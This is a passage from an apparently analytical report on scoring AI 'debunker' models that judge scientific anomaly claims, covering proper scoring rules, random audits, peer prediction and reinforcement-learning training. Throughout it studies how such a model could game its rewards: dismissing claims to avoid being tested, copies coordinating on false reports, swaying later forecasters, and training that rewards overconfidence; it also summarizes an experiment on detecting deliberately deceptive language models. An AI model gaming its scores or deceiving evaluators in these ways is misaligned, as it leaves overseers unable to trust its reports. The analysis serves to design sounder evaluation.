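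Penalties need the same treatment, because pay measured against a baseline can be negative and a fine due in ten years is easy to ignore. The debunker's owner would therefore have to deposit the largest possible loss at the start. Paying 1 minus the Brier penalty avoids fines but ties up far more of the laboratory's money.

Escrow works for a company that runs debunkers, because the company can collect long after it has replaced the software. It does little for a model whose only reward is a training signal. For such a model, interest just means a larger reward for slow claims. If the model has a 30% chance of being replaced each year, a reward that arrives after ten years would have to be about 35 times the normal size to offset that risk. The model would usually be replaced before receiving it, and training works poorly when it depends on a few very large rewards that rarely arrive.

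### Choosing claims that settle quickly

A laboratory can also avoid the wait by scoring its debunker on claims with a test already scheduled, as in the psychology markets. It has to choose the claims by the date of the test, and the test has to settle each claim whether it is an artifact or a discovery. If the laboratory instead collects claims that settled quickly, the pool will again contain too few discoveries or too many.

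Quick claims give the debunker practice and the laboratory a track record within months, but the skill may not carry over to slower claims. The tournaments that Tetlock and colleagues describe used questions that resolved quickly and that experts placed between 10% and 90%. They say that nobody has tested whether the same selection and training would help with very rare events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink as events get rarer. Anomalies involve both rare events and slow answers. A debunker trained on claims that one more night of telescope time can settle might become very good at finding bad pixels but learn nothing about a fault like Pioneer's, which took a thermal model of the whole spacecraft to explain.

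If the debunker can tell which claims have a test date, it has no reason to work on the others. The laboratory can hide the schedule, or wait for the debunker's report and then pick claims at random for quick testing, so that any claim might be scored soon. But random testing works only for claims that somebody can test quickly. In 1998, for example, nobody could have scheduled the recovery of Pioneer's telemetry.

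## When the verdict decides whether a claim is tested

Replication is expensive, so a laboratory will usually spend its budget on the claims its debunker considers promising and drop the rest. It never learns whether the dropped claims were artifacts, so the debunker's report determines whether there will be an outcome to score.

Suppose the laboratory replicates only the claims that the debunker puts at 10% or more, applies the Brier penalty to those, and records a penalty of zero for the rest. In the running example, an honest report of 44.1% on a flagged claim has an expected penalty of 0.25, or about 17 over the 68 flags. A debunker that states 0% for every claim gets no penalty at all, because none of the claims are tested. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but that makes honest reporting the best strategy only when the laboratory will score the claim whatever the debunker states.

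If the laboratory instead pays 1 minus the penalty for tested claims and nothing for the rest, the debunker will send the whole pool for replication. Even when it estimates a 2.1% chance that a claim is real, it can state 10%, trigger a test and earn an expected 0.97. Baseline-relative pay works better because an honest report on a flagged claim earns 0.15 on average and a dismissal earns zero, which gives the debunker an incentive to report its flags. But it earns zero for a dismissed claim whether it states 0.1% or 9%, and nobody finds the 20 discoveries among its dismissals.

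### Selective labels

This problem also arises in other fields. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017 as "selective labels", outcomes known only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. Medical researchers had long used the term "verification bias" for a closely related problem, in which doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect are ill. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have come back for trial.

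Selective labels make a dismissive debunker look good. After testing the 68 flagged claims, the laboratory knows of 30 discoveries and no misses. If the debunker flagged only its 20 strongest claims, 80% of its flags would be right instead of 44%, and its record would not show the 34 discoveries it dismissed.

Statistical corrections rely on two conditions: among cases that look alike in the records, the choice of which to test must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being tested. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both for its main estimates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that adjustment fails when the people choosing used unrecorded information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the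 presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without hidden information. The laboratory here has recorded the reason for its choice, the debunker's report, but it has no tested claims below 10% from which to estimate anything.

### What decision markets require

Economists found the same problem in decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999 for choosing between options. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the organizer picks the one with the best forecast and voids the bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives traders a reason to misstate their forecasts.

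*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast.

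Chen and colleagues prove that a market can guarantee honest reports only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the organizer will never choose, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. When every option has a chance, the organizer can keep reports honest by dividing the score by the probability of choosing the option it chose. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who grades one question per exam. If the assistant might pick any question and divides its mark by the chance of picking it, students can expect the same grade as if the assistant had marked everything.

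The laboratory's position is easier than the company's because declining to replicate a claim produces no result that anyone needs to forecast. Only replication needs a nonzero chance of being chosen, so the laboratory can still test every claim at 10% or above.

### Random audits

Let the laboratory test each claim reported below 10% with a probability of 5%, and multiply the score by 20 when it does. Claims it doesn't test score zero. If the debunker states r and the truth is x, its expected score over the random draw is

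0.05 × 20 × S(r, x) + 0.95 × 0 = S(r, x)

This holds whether x is 1 or 0, and so also on average over the debunker's beliefs. Reports of 10% or more earn S(r, x) directly. So the expected score is the same as if the laboratory tested every claim, and under a strictly proper rule the best report is again the debunker's real belief. The draw must come after the report, and the debunker must not be able to predict it.

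The random draw also means that a debunker doesn't have to consider what the choice of tests reveals about a claim, as they would if the laboratory chose using private information. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) describe a similar problem in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. A market might forecast higher mortality with a health program than without it, even if the program works, because governments adopt such programs only when mortality is high.

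The disadvantage is that scores become noisier. If m is the expected score on a claim, the variance rises from E[S²] − m² to 20E[S²] − m², which is roughly 20 times as much for a dismissed claim. With baseline-relative Brier scoring, variance over the whole pool rises by only about 10%, because scores on dismissed claims are tiny. When the debunker has put a claim at 2.1% and it is audited, the debunker scores 0.04 if the claim is an artifact and −1.10 if it is a discovery. The informed debunker now needs about 420 claims, instead of 380, before its expected lead over the constant answer reaches two standard errors, and the laboratory has to test only about 48 of them.

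| Chance of an audit | Weight | Tests per 1,000 claims | Claims needed, Brier | Claims needed, logarithmic | Chance of auditing any of the 20 dismissed discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 77 | 580 | 2,180 | 18% |
| 5% | 20 | 115 | 420 | 590 | 64% |
| 20% | 5 | 254 | 390 | 300 | 99% |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 380 | 220 | 100% |

The logarithmic score gives dismissals more weight than the Brier score does, so its reliability falls more when few of them are tested. With either score, the laboratory should subtract the baseline before multiplying. If it instead multiplied (1 − Brier penalty) by 20, the standard deviation of the debunker's total over the pool would rise from about 4 to about 130, while the informed debunker's lead is only 11.

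Because the Brier score barely penalizes overconfident dismissals, the laboratory should also look at the audit results themselves. If the debunker states 0.1% for claims of which 2.1% are real, the laboratory needs about 140 audits, or three pools' worth, for a 95% chance of finding at least one dismissed discovery. Finding one could be bad luck, since a debunker whose 0.1% was accurate would still have a 13% chance of at least one in that many audits. Finding two would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, but the laboratory would need about 220 audits for a 95% chance of finding that many.

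Those figures assume perfect tests. If replications falsely confirm 5% of artifacts and miss 10% of discoveries, as in the earlier example, the 47 audits in one pool will produce about 2.3 false confirmations and 0.9 real ones. It would then take roughly 1,500 audits to tell the overconfident debunker from an accurate one. Repeating each test that confirms a claim avoids most of the extra audits if the errors are independent.

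Audits also look wasteful. If each takes 10 hours of telescope time, 47 audits use 470 hours and find about one discovery, which the laboratory in the earlier example valued at 100 hours. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take actions one expects to be bad may not be credible. Once the reports are in, the laboratory is tempted to skip the audits, and a debunker that expects this no longer has a reason to dismiss claims carefully. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact decision rule as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen. Drawing the audits publicly and setting aside money for the tests would help earn that trust.

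Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues ran such a lottery on real replications in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 published experiments, and promised to replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the other 17 at random. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being chosen, so payoffs on the two chosen were multiplied by 8.5. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.71). This shows that the procedure is workable and that prices stay informative under it. There was no comparison market without a random draw, so we can't tell whether the draw made traders more honest. The design also guaranteed tests of the least promising studies, which a laboratory looking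 for discoveries would rarely want.

### Claims that nobody can test

Some claims can't enter the lottery. A burst from a source that never repeats may leave nothing to measure again, and no laboratory will build a new underground detector just to test a randomly selected claim. If the chance of an audit is zero, the score can't be weighted by its inverse. A very small chance isn't much better, since a chance of 1 in 1,000 means multiplying the score by 1,000. By the argument about the two traders, no weighting can give people an incentive to report honestly on claims that have no chance of being tested.

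Untestable claims should be set aside before anyone forecasts them. Holzmeister and colleagues began with 44 papers and dropped three because they couldn't feasibly replicate them. The debunker should not make this decision, because it could protect a doubtful dismissal by declaring the claim untestable. The laboratory can still ask for a probability and give it some weight if the debunker has done well on similar testable claims, but it is then relying on the debunker's habits rather than on an incentive to be accurate. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying for forecasts of some observable stand-in for the result, which separates the score from the decision and removes the need for a lottery. The laboratory would still have to find a stand-in that the debunker can't predict more easily than the truth.

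### Paying for advice instead

A laboratory that can't afford audits could stop asking for a probability for every claim and ask only which claims to test. Othman and Sandholm found rules under which an adviser does best by steering the decision maker to the option most likely to succeed and honestly stating that option's chance of success. The adviser's forecasts for the other options may still be false.

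The ordinary Brier score is the wrong way to reward advice that decides which claims are tested. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an adviser choosing between a good option with many equally likely results and a bad one with a certain result. An adviser rewarded by Brier score recommends the bad option because its result is easier to forecast. Similarly, a debunker that could choose which claims to have tested, and was scored only on those, would recommend testing obvious artifacts.

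Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every rule that avoids this amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. If a test takes 10 hours and a confirmed discovery is worth 100 hours, the laboratory could credit the debunker with 1% of the net gain. If p is the chance that the claim is real, the debunker then recommends a test whenever 100p − 10 is positive, or p exceeds 10%, and the laboratory never has to test a claim at random. If the laboratory offers shares at rising prices, the debunker buys until the price reaches its own estimate of their value. For a claim with a 44% chance of being real, that value is 34 hours, and the laboratory can work out the 44% from it.

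However, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no adviser may profit when the project fails, so the laboratory can't reward a debunker for recommending a test that exposes an artifact. The laboratory also learns nothing about dismissed claims except that the debunker thought they weren't worth testing. If the debunker's owner has its own stake in the decision, for example because it also sells the finder, the laboratory would have to compensate the owner for recommendations that hurt its business. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that include such compensation.

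Another approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if two or more forecasters receive scores that sum to zero, and the decision maker follows the most optimistic forecast, then in equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option without randomizing. A forecaster no longer benefits from steering the decision toward an option that is easy to predict, because that helps its rivals too. But two debunkers built on the same model may well make the same mistakes, and a discovery that both dismiss would still go untested.

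### When the forecaster can change the result

An audit corrects for the debunker's influence over whether a test happens, but not for influence over its result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on scoring, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could affect the event.

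Suppose the replication team puts less effort into claims the debunker doubts. If the debunker honestly reports 20%, the claim has a 20% chance of confirmation, and each 10-point change in the report moves that chance 3 points in the same direction. Reporting 0% instead of 20% lowers the chance of confirmation to 14% and the expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.14, so 0% is the debunker's best report. With baseline-relative pay, its best report is about 31%, which raises the chance to 23%. Subtracting the baseline's score is harmless when the debunker can't affect the outcome, but here it rewards the debunker for making surprising results more likely.

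Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the normal case. When a report can influence the outcome, the best-scoring report generally differs from the probability that results from it, and errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their simulations. In terms of the payment curve G, the gap at the best report (unless that is 0% or 100%) is

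influence × |G′(r)| / G″(r)

where influence is how far the true probability moves per point of the report, 0.3 in this example. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can make the gap as small as the laboratory likes if the influence is limited. But keeping it to 1 percentage point here would require a bend at least 30 times the slope, so payments would have to grow exponentially with the report. With more than two outcomes, such as "confirmed", "explained" and "still open", Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion about strictly proper rules in a model with audits, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation there.

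A debunker that helps design the replication has more direct influence, which it can use without misreporting anything. In the OPERA example, the debunker forecast a 63% chance of confirmation on the same detector and 6% on an independent one. With a 5% baseline, it would score 0.34 on average from the repeat on the same detector and almost nothing from the independent test, so it would choose the test that reproduced the fault. Under the plain Brier penalty it would prefer the independent test, but for a bad reason, since it would also prefer any test too weak to detect a real effect.

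Separating the forecaster from the tester removes this kind of influence. Someone other than the debunker should fix the instrument, the sample size and the criterion for success before the debunker reports. Holzmeister and colleagues registered a replication plan for each of the 41 studies before they collected any forecasts. The debunker's report should stay sealed until the result is in, so that the testers can't adjust their effort to it. Mixing the 47 audits with the 68 tests of flagged claims hides from the testers which claims the debunker expects to fail. The debunker should still suggest checks, because it may know the apparatus better than anyone, but the tester decides which to run.

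Audits are still needed with separation, because an independent tester can't test a claim that nobody sends it. Separation also doesn't fix the tester's own incentives, and a tester rewarded for confirmations will find too many. A tester that runs on the same model as the debunker may also guess the sealed forecast from the claim itself.

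## Paying before the truth is known

A replication can take ten years, and some claims never get one. The laboratory can pay sooner if it compares the debunker's report with other forecasts of the same claim, an approach called peer prediction. This is quick and fairly cheap, but it depends on the other forecasts being correlated with the truth, and forecasters can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

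### A later forecast in place of the outcome

Suppose a debunker reports today and a better-informed forecaster reports on the same claim next month. As before, q is the probability the debunker believes and r is the one it states. Let y be the later forecast. If the laboratory uses y in place of the outcome, the Brier penalty is (r − y)², and its expected value is

(r − E[y])² + Var(y)

where E[y] is the later forecast the debunker expects on average and Var(y) is its variance. As long as the debunker can't influence y, its best report is E[y]. Honesty is therefore optimal when the debunker expects the later forecast to equal its own belief on average, so that E[y] = q. The logarithmic score leads to the same condition.

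The condition holds if the later forecaster knows everything the debunker knows and updates correctly on anything new. In the running example, further investigation moves the forecast for each flagged claim from 44.1% to either 80% or 29.2%, but the average across all flagged claims is still 44.1%. A debunker that expected the later forecast to be higher on average should already have raised its own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove the general result for a later forecaster who sees an honest report and believes it.

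With a 5% baseline, the debunker's expected pay for a flag is 0.153 whether the laboratory scores it against this later forecast or against the truth. Using the forecast lowers the standard deviation of that pay from 0.39 to 0.18, because a later forecast moves less than an outcome that must be 0 or 1. So a good later forecast would give the laboratory its scores sooner and with less noise.

A biased later forecast distorts the debunker's incentive. If the later forecasters are too skeptical and give such claims a probability of 20% on average, the debunker does best to report 20%, and without an outcome the laboratory may never notice the bias.

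The debunker also has a reason to misreport its beliefs when the later forecaster can't see its report. Suppose the later forecaster judges the claim from scratch, with the same skill as the debunker. It will often miss what the debunker found, so on average it gives 14% to a claim the debunker flagged and 4% to one the debunker dismissed. The debunker then scores best by reporting those averages, which are both closer to the 5% base rate than its real beliefs.

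If the later forecaster sees the debunker's report, the debunker can manipulate the later forecast. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence justifies either 49% or 99%. The second has almost no evidence of its own and roughly repeats the first's report. The first is paid the average logarithmic score, y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r), where r is its own report and y is the second's. If its evidence justifies 49% and it reports 49%, it scores about −0.69. If it reports 99% instead, the second follows and the first scores about −0.055, because agreement near certainty scores higher than agreement near 50%. The later forecaster therefore needs enough evidence of its own that a false report barely changes its forecast.

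### Agreement, peer prediction and truth serum

The simplest scheme pays two debunkers whenever they return the same verdict. Lehmann traces this "output agreement" to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players label an image and score points if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is better off typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

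A debunker with unusual evidence has the same problem. Suppose two debunkers are as skilled as the one in the running example and make errors independently. When one flags a claim, the other flags it only 29% of the time. So "artifact" is the better answer even for a flagged claim and an honest fellow debunker.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer-prediction method (2005) corrects for how rare each verdict is. The laboratory translates each debunker's verdict into a forecast of the other's. "Discovery" becomes a 29% chance that the other also says "discovery", and "artifact" becomes a 5% chance. A proper scoring rule scores this forecast against what the other debunker says. If the other is honest, a debunker that has flagged a claim believes the chance is 29%, so it expects to score best by saying "discovery". The laboratory has to know the base rate and how skilled the debunkers are,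 and the debunkers have to share those beliefs. Lehmann doubts that such assumptions hold in most applications.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the laboratory to know the base rate. It asks each debunker for a verdict and for a prediction of how many others will give each verdict. The verdict earns

ln(actual share giving that verdict / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, and a second score penalizes inaccurate predictions. A verdict therefore pays well if it is more common than the group expected.

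Suppose a large group of debunkers judges a claim that is really a discovery, and 60% of them say "discovery". Those who flagged the claim predict a share of 29% and the others predict 5%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is 14%, so the verdict "discovery" scores 1.42. If the claim is an artifact, only 4% say "discovery", slightly fewer than predicted, and the verdict scores -0.33. A debunker that has flagged the claim expects to score 0.44 by saying "discovery" and -0.29 by saying "artifact". A minority verdict can therefore have the higher expected score, but the debunkers must still start from the same prior. The original method also needs a large group, though later versions work with as few as two people.

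The experiments on the truth serum provide little evidence of how a model trained on its scores would behave. According to Lehmann, most told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the mechanism. Telling them this did make answers more accurate, but it tests whether people believe the promise. In one exception, by Weaver and Prelec, participants saw only their scores during the survey, and they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as it progressed.

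### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict each other's predictions. The organizer splits forecasters with good track records into two separate groups. Each forecaster's prize decreases with the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and come close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

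Low effort can also be an equilibrium when forecasters are rewarded for agreeing. In one of their examples, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. Zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick web search and 500 million takes serious modeling, but if two forecasters choose the same one of these numbers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. The proposed remedy assumes that one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer.

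Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other group hasn't found. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they learn. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance they all miss it is 0.5%. Debunkers built on the same model would not search independently, so adding more of them would help much less.

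Karger and colleagues tested the method in a preregistered, randomized experiment in June 2021. Participants, who were recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 of the 1,479 participants remained. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, and a second to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The five best in each of these groups won $100. In the control group, five winners were drawn at random. The errors below are on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

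| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (not randomized) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the middle forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the secondary measure, five points from each person's range of possible values, scoring against outcomes did better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03).

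This is decent evidence that people will work to match a panel they trust, but weaker evidence about two groups that score each other. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters' forecasts, which the organizers scored against real outcomes, and that they probably considered those forecasts close to the truth. The questions also weren't about rare events. For rare events, Lehmann reports a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which a related method, scoring people against a combined forecast, improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

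In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or policy bundles would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Lehmann describes the teams' medians as fairly similar. That shows the method is workable, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies governments didn't adopt.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that uses its own last forecast as the outcome. Debunkers report in turn, and each sees every earlier report. After each report, the market closes with probability α. The last report before it closes becomes the reference, y. If a debunker changes the forecast from r₀ to r, it earns

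y ln(r / r₀) + (1 − y) ln((1 − r) / (1 − r₀))

which is the logarithmic market scoring rule with y in place of the outcome. The last k debunkers, including the final one, get a flat fee instead.

The last k debunkers get a flat fee because a debunker close to the end could sway the final forecast with a false report, as in the 49% example. Since the market closes at random, debunkers can't know that they are among the last k, so they all have a reason to report as if they will be scored. If the laboratory wants an average of 20 scored debunkers and 25 on the flat fee, it sets α to 1/45. Any given debunker then has a 43% chance of getting the fee.

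Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no debunker gains by lying if all the others are honest. The debunkers must be rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior, and each have at least some evidence. Their evidence must also be independent given the truth, so among artifacts, one debunker being fooled must not make it more likely that another was, and the same must hold among discoveries.

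The formula for k depends on how informative each debunker's evidence is. For debunkers as skilled as the one in the running example, it guarantees honesty with k = 25, which is a cautious bound. Suppose the first debunker believes a claim has a 2.1% chance of being real but reports 44%. If one honest debunker follows, lying earns 0.23 on average, compared with 0.01 for telling the truth. If two follow, lying loses 0.02 on average, so two would be enough to deter this lie, provided their evidence is independent. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested the market and consider testing it the most important next step.

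### When every debunker says "artifact"

All these methods make honesty attractive only if the other forecasters are honest. The hard case is a group of debunkers who all say "artifact" without looking at the data. The table shows the average pay per claim in the running example, assuming that honest debunkers make independent errors. In the schemes where forecasters report probabilities, the constant answers are 0% and 100%.

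| Scheme | Honest group | Everyone says "artifact" | Everyone says "discovery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, 1 per match | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer prediction, 1 minus Brier penalty | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.49 |
| Peer prediction, relative to a 6.8% baseline | 0.0035 | 0.0019 | 0.36 |
| Bayesian truth serum, both parts weighted equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reciprocal scoring, 1 minus squared distance | below 1 | 1 | 1 |
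| Self-resolving market, first debunker | 0.055 | 0.051 | 3.0 |
| Self-resolving market, later debunkers | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

Output agreement and reciprocal scoring give the maximum score when everyone always gives the same answer. Peer prediction with a plain Brier score also gives a higher score for always saying "artifact" than for honesty. Subtracting a baseline makes honesty score higher than always saying "artifact", because the laboratory expects honest debunkers to say "discovery" only 6.8% of the time, and the expected verdict of "artifact" then scores little. But a group that always says "discovery" then scores about 100 times as much as an honest one. The truth serum's scores sum to zero when its two parts have equal weight, so the group as a whole gains nothing from being honest.

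The self-resolving market does better because copying the previous report earns nothing. If every debunker repeats the laboratory's starting 5%, nobody earns anything. But if they all agree to report some other number, the first debunker earns money for moving the forecast to it. Moving it from 5% to 0% earns 0.051 per claim, nearly as much as an honest first debunker earns, and moving it to 100% earns 3.0. Debunkers can also earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0% and 100% if the laboratory scores each report against the one a fixed, even number of places later instead of against the final one.

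People find such loopholes quickly. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed wage were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort, which favored the fixed wage. But a model in training also plays the same game repeatedly, so the result is a reasonable warning.

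### Copies of one language model

A laboratory would probably run many copies of the same model, because that is the cheapest way to get several forecasts. Copies that read the same data will tend to make the same mistakes. Ten copies checking OPERA's timestamps could all have missed the loose cable. If an overconfident model gives claims a 0.1% chance of being real when 2.1% of them are, its copies will probably agree, so every copy will get a near-perfect score.

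Shared errors can also create false certainty. Suppose three copies of a debunker flag a claim for the same reason, but each treats its own flag as new evidence. They report 44%, 92% and 99.4% in turn, although the chance that the claim is real is still 44%. If the first copy foresees this, it would score best by reporting about 99%.

Another problem arises if a developer trains a single model in every position of a self-resolving market and adds up the scores. The proofs assume that each debunker pursues only its own score, but this training can favor changes that raise the total. The total is 3.0 per claim when every debunker says "discovery", while an honest group can't average more than 0.199, even if its final forecast is always right. Training different models separately and giving them different data or instruments would reduce both problems.

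Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models, including copies of one model. They score an answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, predict another participant's answer:

ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

The idea is that an informed, honest answer helps an expert predict what others will say, even if the expert couldn't solve the problem itself. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward when all the models share a prior, and approximately an equilibrium when their priors differ but the groups of participants and experts are large and varied.

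In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, supplied the answers, and a model with only 135 million parameters was the expert. The questions came from a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, and the scoring never used the correct answers. The training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, and worked better than training on the direct judgments of a model with 7 billion parameters.

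Small experts also detected deception well. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the experts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

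The scores did less well at measuring correctness. With a half-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so right answers tended to score lower. Direct judgments by a model of that size reached 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and averaging by subject raised the figure to 0.50 overall, with 0.75 for physics and 0.02 for the humanities. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model were compared head-to-head, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

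The method can also fail when many participants deceive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the group was deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Debunkers that share an honest mistake could cause the same failure, since each one's wrong answer helps predict the others'. The questions also had known answers, and many came from standard tests that the models may have seen in training, so a new anomaly would be a harder case.

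### Paying part now and the rest later

The laboratory can combine a quick score with a later one. Suppose it gives weight w to the Brier score against a later forecast and 1 − w to the Brier score against the replication. The debunker's best report is then

w × E[y] + (1 − w) × q

If the later forecasters are too skeptical and their forecasts average 20%, a debunker whose own estimate is 44% does best to report 20% when the laboratory uses only those forecasts, and 32% when it weights the two scores equally.

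Even a small weight on the truth can stop a group of debunkers from always answering "artifact". If everyone else reports 0% and the weights are equal, a debunker that has flagged a claim does best to report 22%. Others with the same evidence have the same reason to raise their reports, which pushes the best report higher until everyone reports 44%. Karger and colleagues get a similar result in a model where forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. A payment tied to replication would give software a comparable incentive. Debunkers with different evidence would still shade their reports toward what they expect from the others, but a constant answer would no longer be their best choice.

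The laboratory could also treat the early payment as an advance. It would first pay the score against the later forecast. When the replication arrives, it would add the score against the real outcome and subtract the advance. The total equals the score against the real outcome, so a patient debunker has no reason to distort its report, however biased the later forecast was. As with escrow, the laboratory would need a deposit in case the correction is negative.

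An impatient debunker gives more weight to the advance. If its owner discounts money at 10% a year and the replication takes ten years, the advance has 61% of the weight and the replication 39%. With the skeptical forecasters, the best report for a 44% claim is then about 29%. If the debunker has a 30% chance of being replaced each year and gets no correction once replaced, its best report is about 21%, hardly better than with no replication. The advance is therefore more useful for paying a company than for rewarding a model that may be replaced before the replication is done.

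Researchers have tried parts of these schemes. *Replication Markets* scored forecasts against a stand-in outcome because most claims would never be tested, and those chosen for replication would take a year to settle. The scoring used Liu and Chen's correction for known error rates. The project compared the resulting forecasts with market prices, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either was right.

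Mandal and colleagues (2020) combined a proper scoring rule with a form of peer prediction and suggested that the mixture would suit long-term forecasts. Lehmann finds the evidence unconvincing, partly because the participants' average error was worse than random guessing and partly because the study compared the participants with forecasts from an earlier tournament instead of with one another. The closest thing to a mixed scheme that worked is Karger and colleagues' experiment, in which the organizers scored the participants against the panel and the panel against real outcomes. But those outcomes were only weeks away, and none of these studies paid an advance and corrected it years later.

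## Training language models on these scores

A proper scoring rule can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each settled claim, the model writes several responses, each ending in a probability. A program scores each response against the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. In principle, the model learns to report the probability it actually assigns to the claim. But training algorithms often rescale rewards before using them, and the rescaled score may no longer be proper.

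### How the algorithm can undo the score

Many of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of a model's responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and the standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction leaves the average direction of training unchanged, but that the division generally changes it.

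Suppose half of a debunker's responses to a flagged claim state 5% and the other half state 44%. Under the Brier score, the 44% responses score 0.59 better if the claim is a discovery and 0.19 worse if it is an artifact. Since 44% of such claims are real, stating 44% scores better on average. But dividing by the standard deviation of the responses' scores makes the two gaps equal. The 44% responses then get +1 for a discovery and −1 for an artifact, which averages −0.12, so training favors 5%. By the same arithmetic, it would later favor 0% over 5%, leaving the debunker completely certain that such claims are artifacts. The Brier score is proper because it penalizes large errors more than small ones, and the division removes that difference.

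Ye and colleagues credit Bereket and Leskovec with showing in 2025 that the division can make models overconfident about yes-or-no outcomes, and extend the result to cases with several possible outcomes. When groups are large, training pushes the model's probability for each outcome toward the true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for that outcome, rescaled so that these targets sum to 1. This can exaggerate the probabilities, flatten them or shift probability from one outcome to another.

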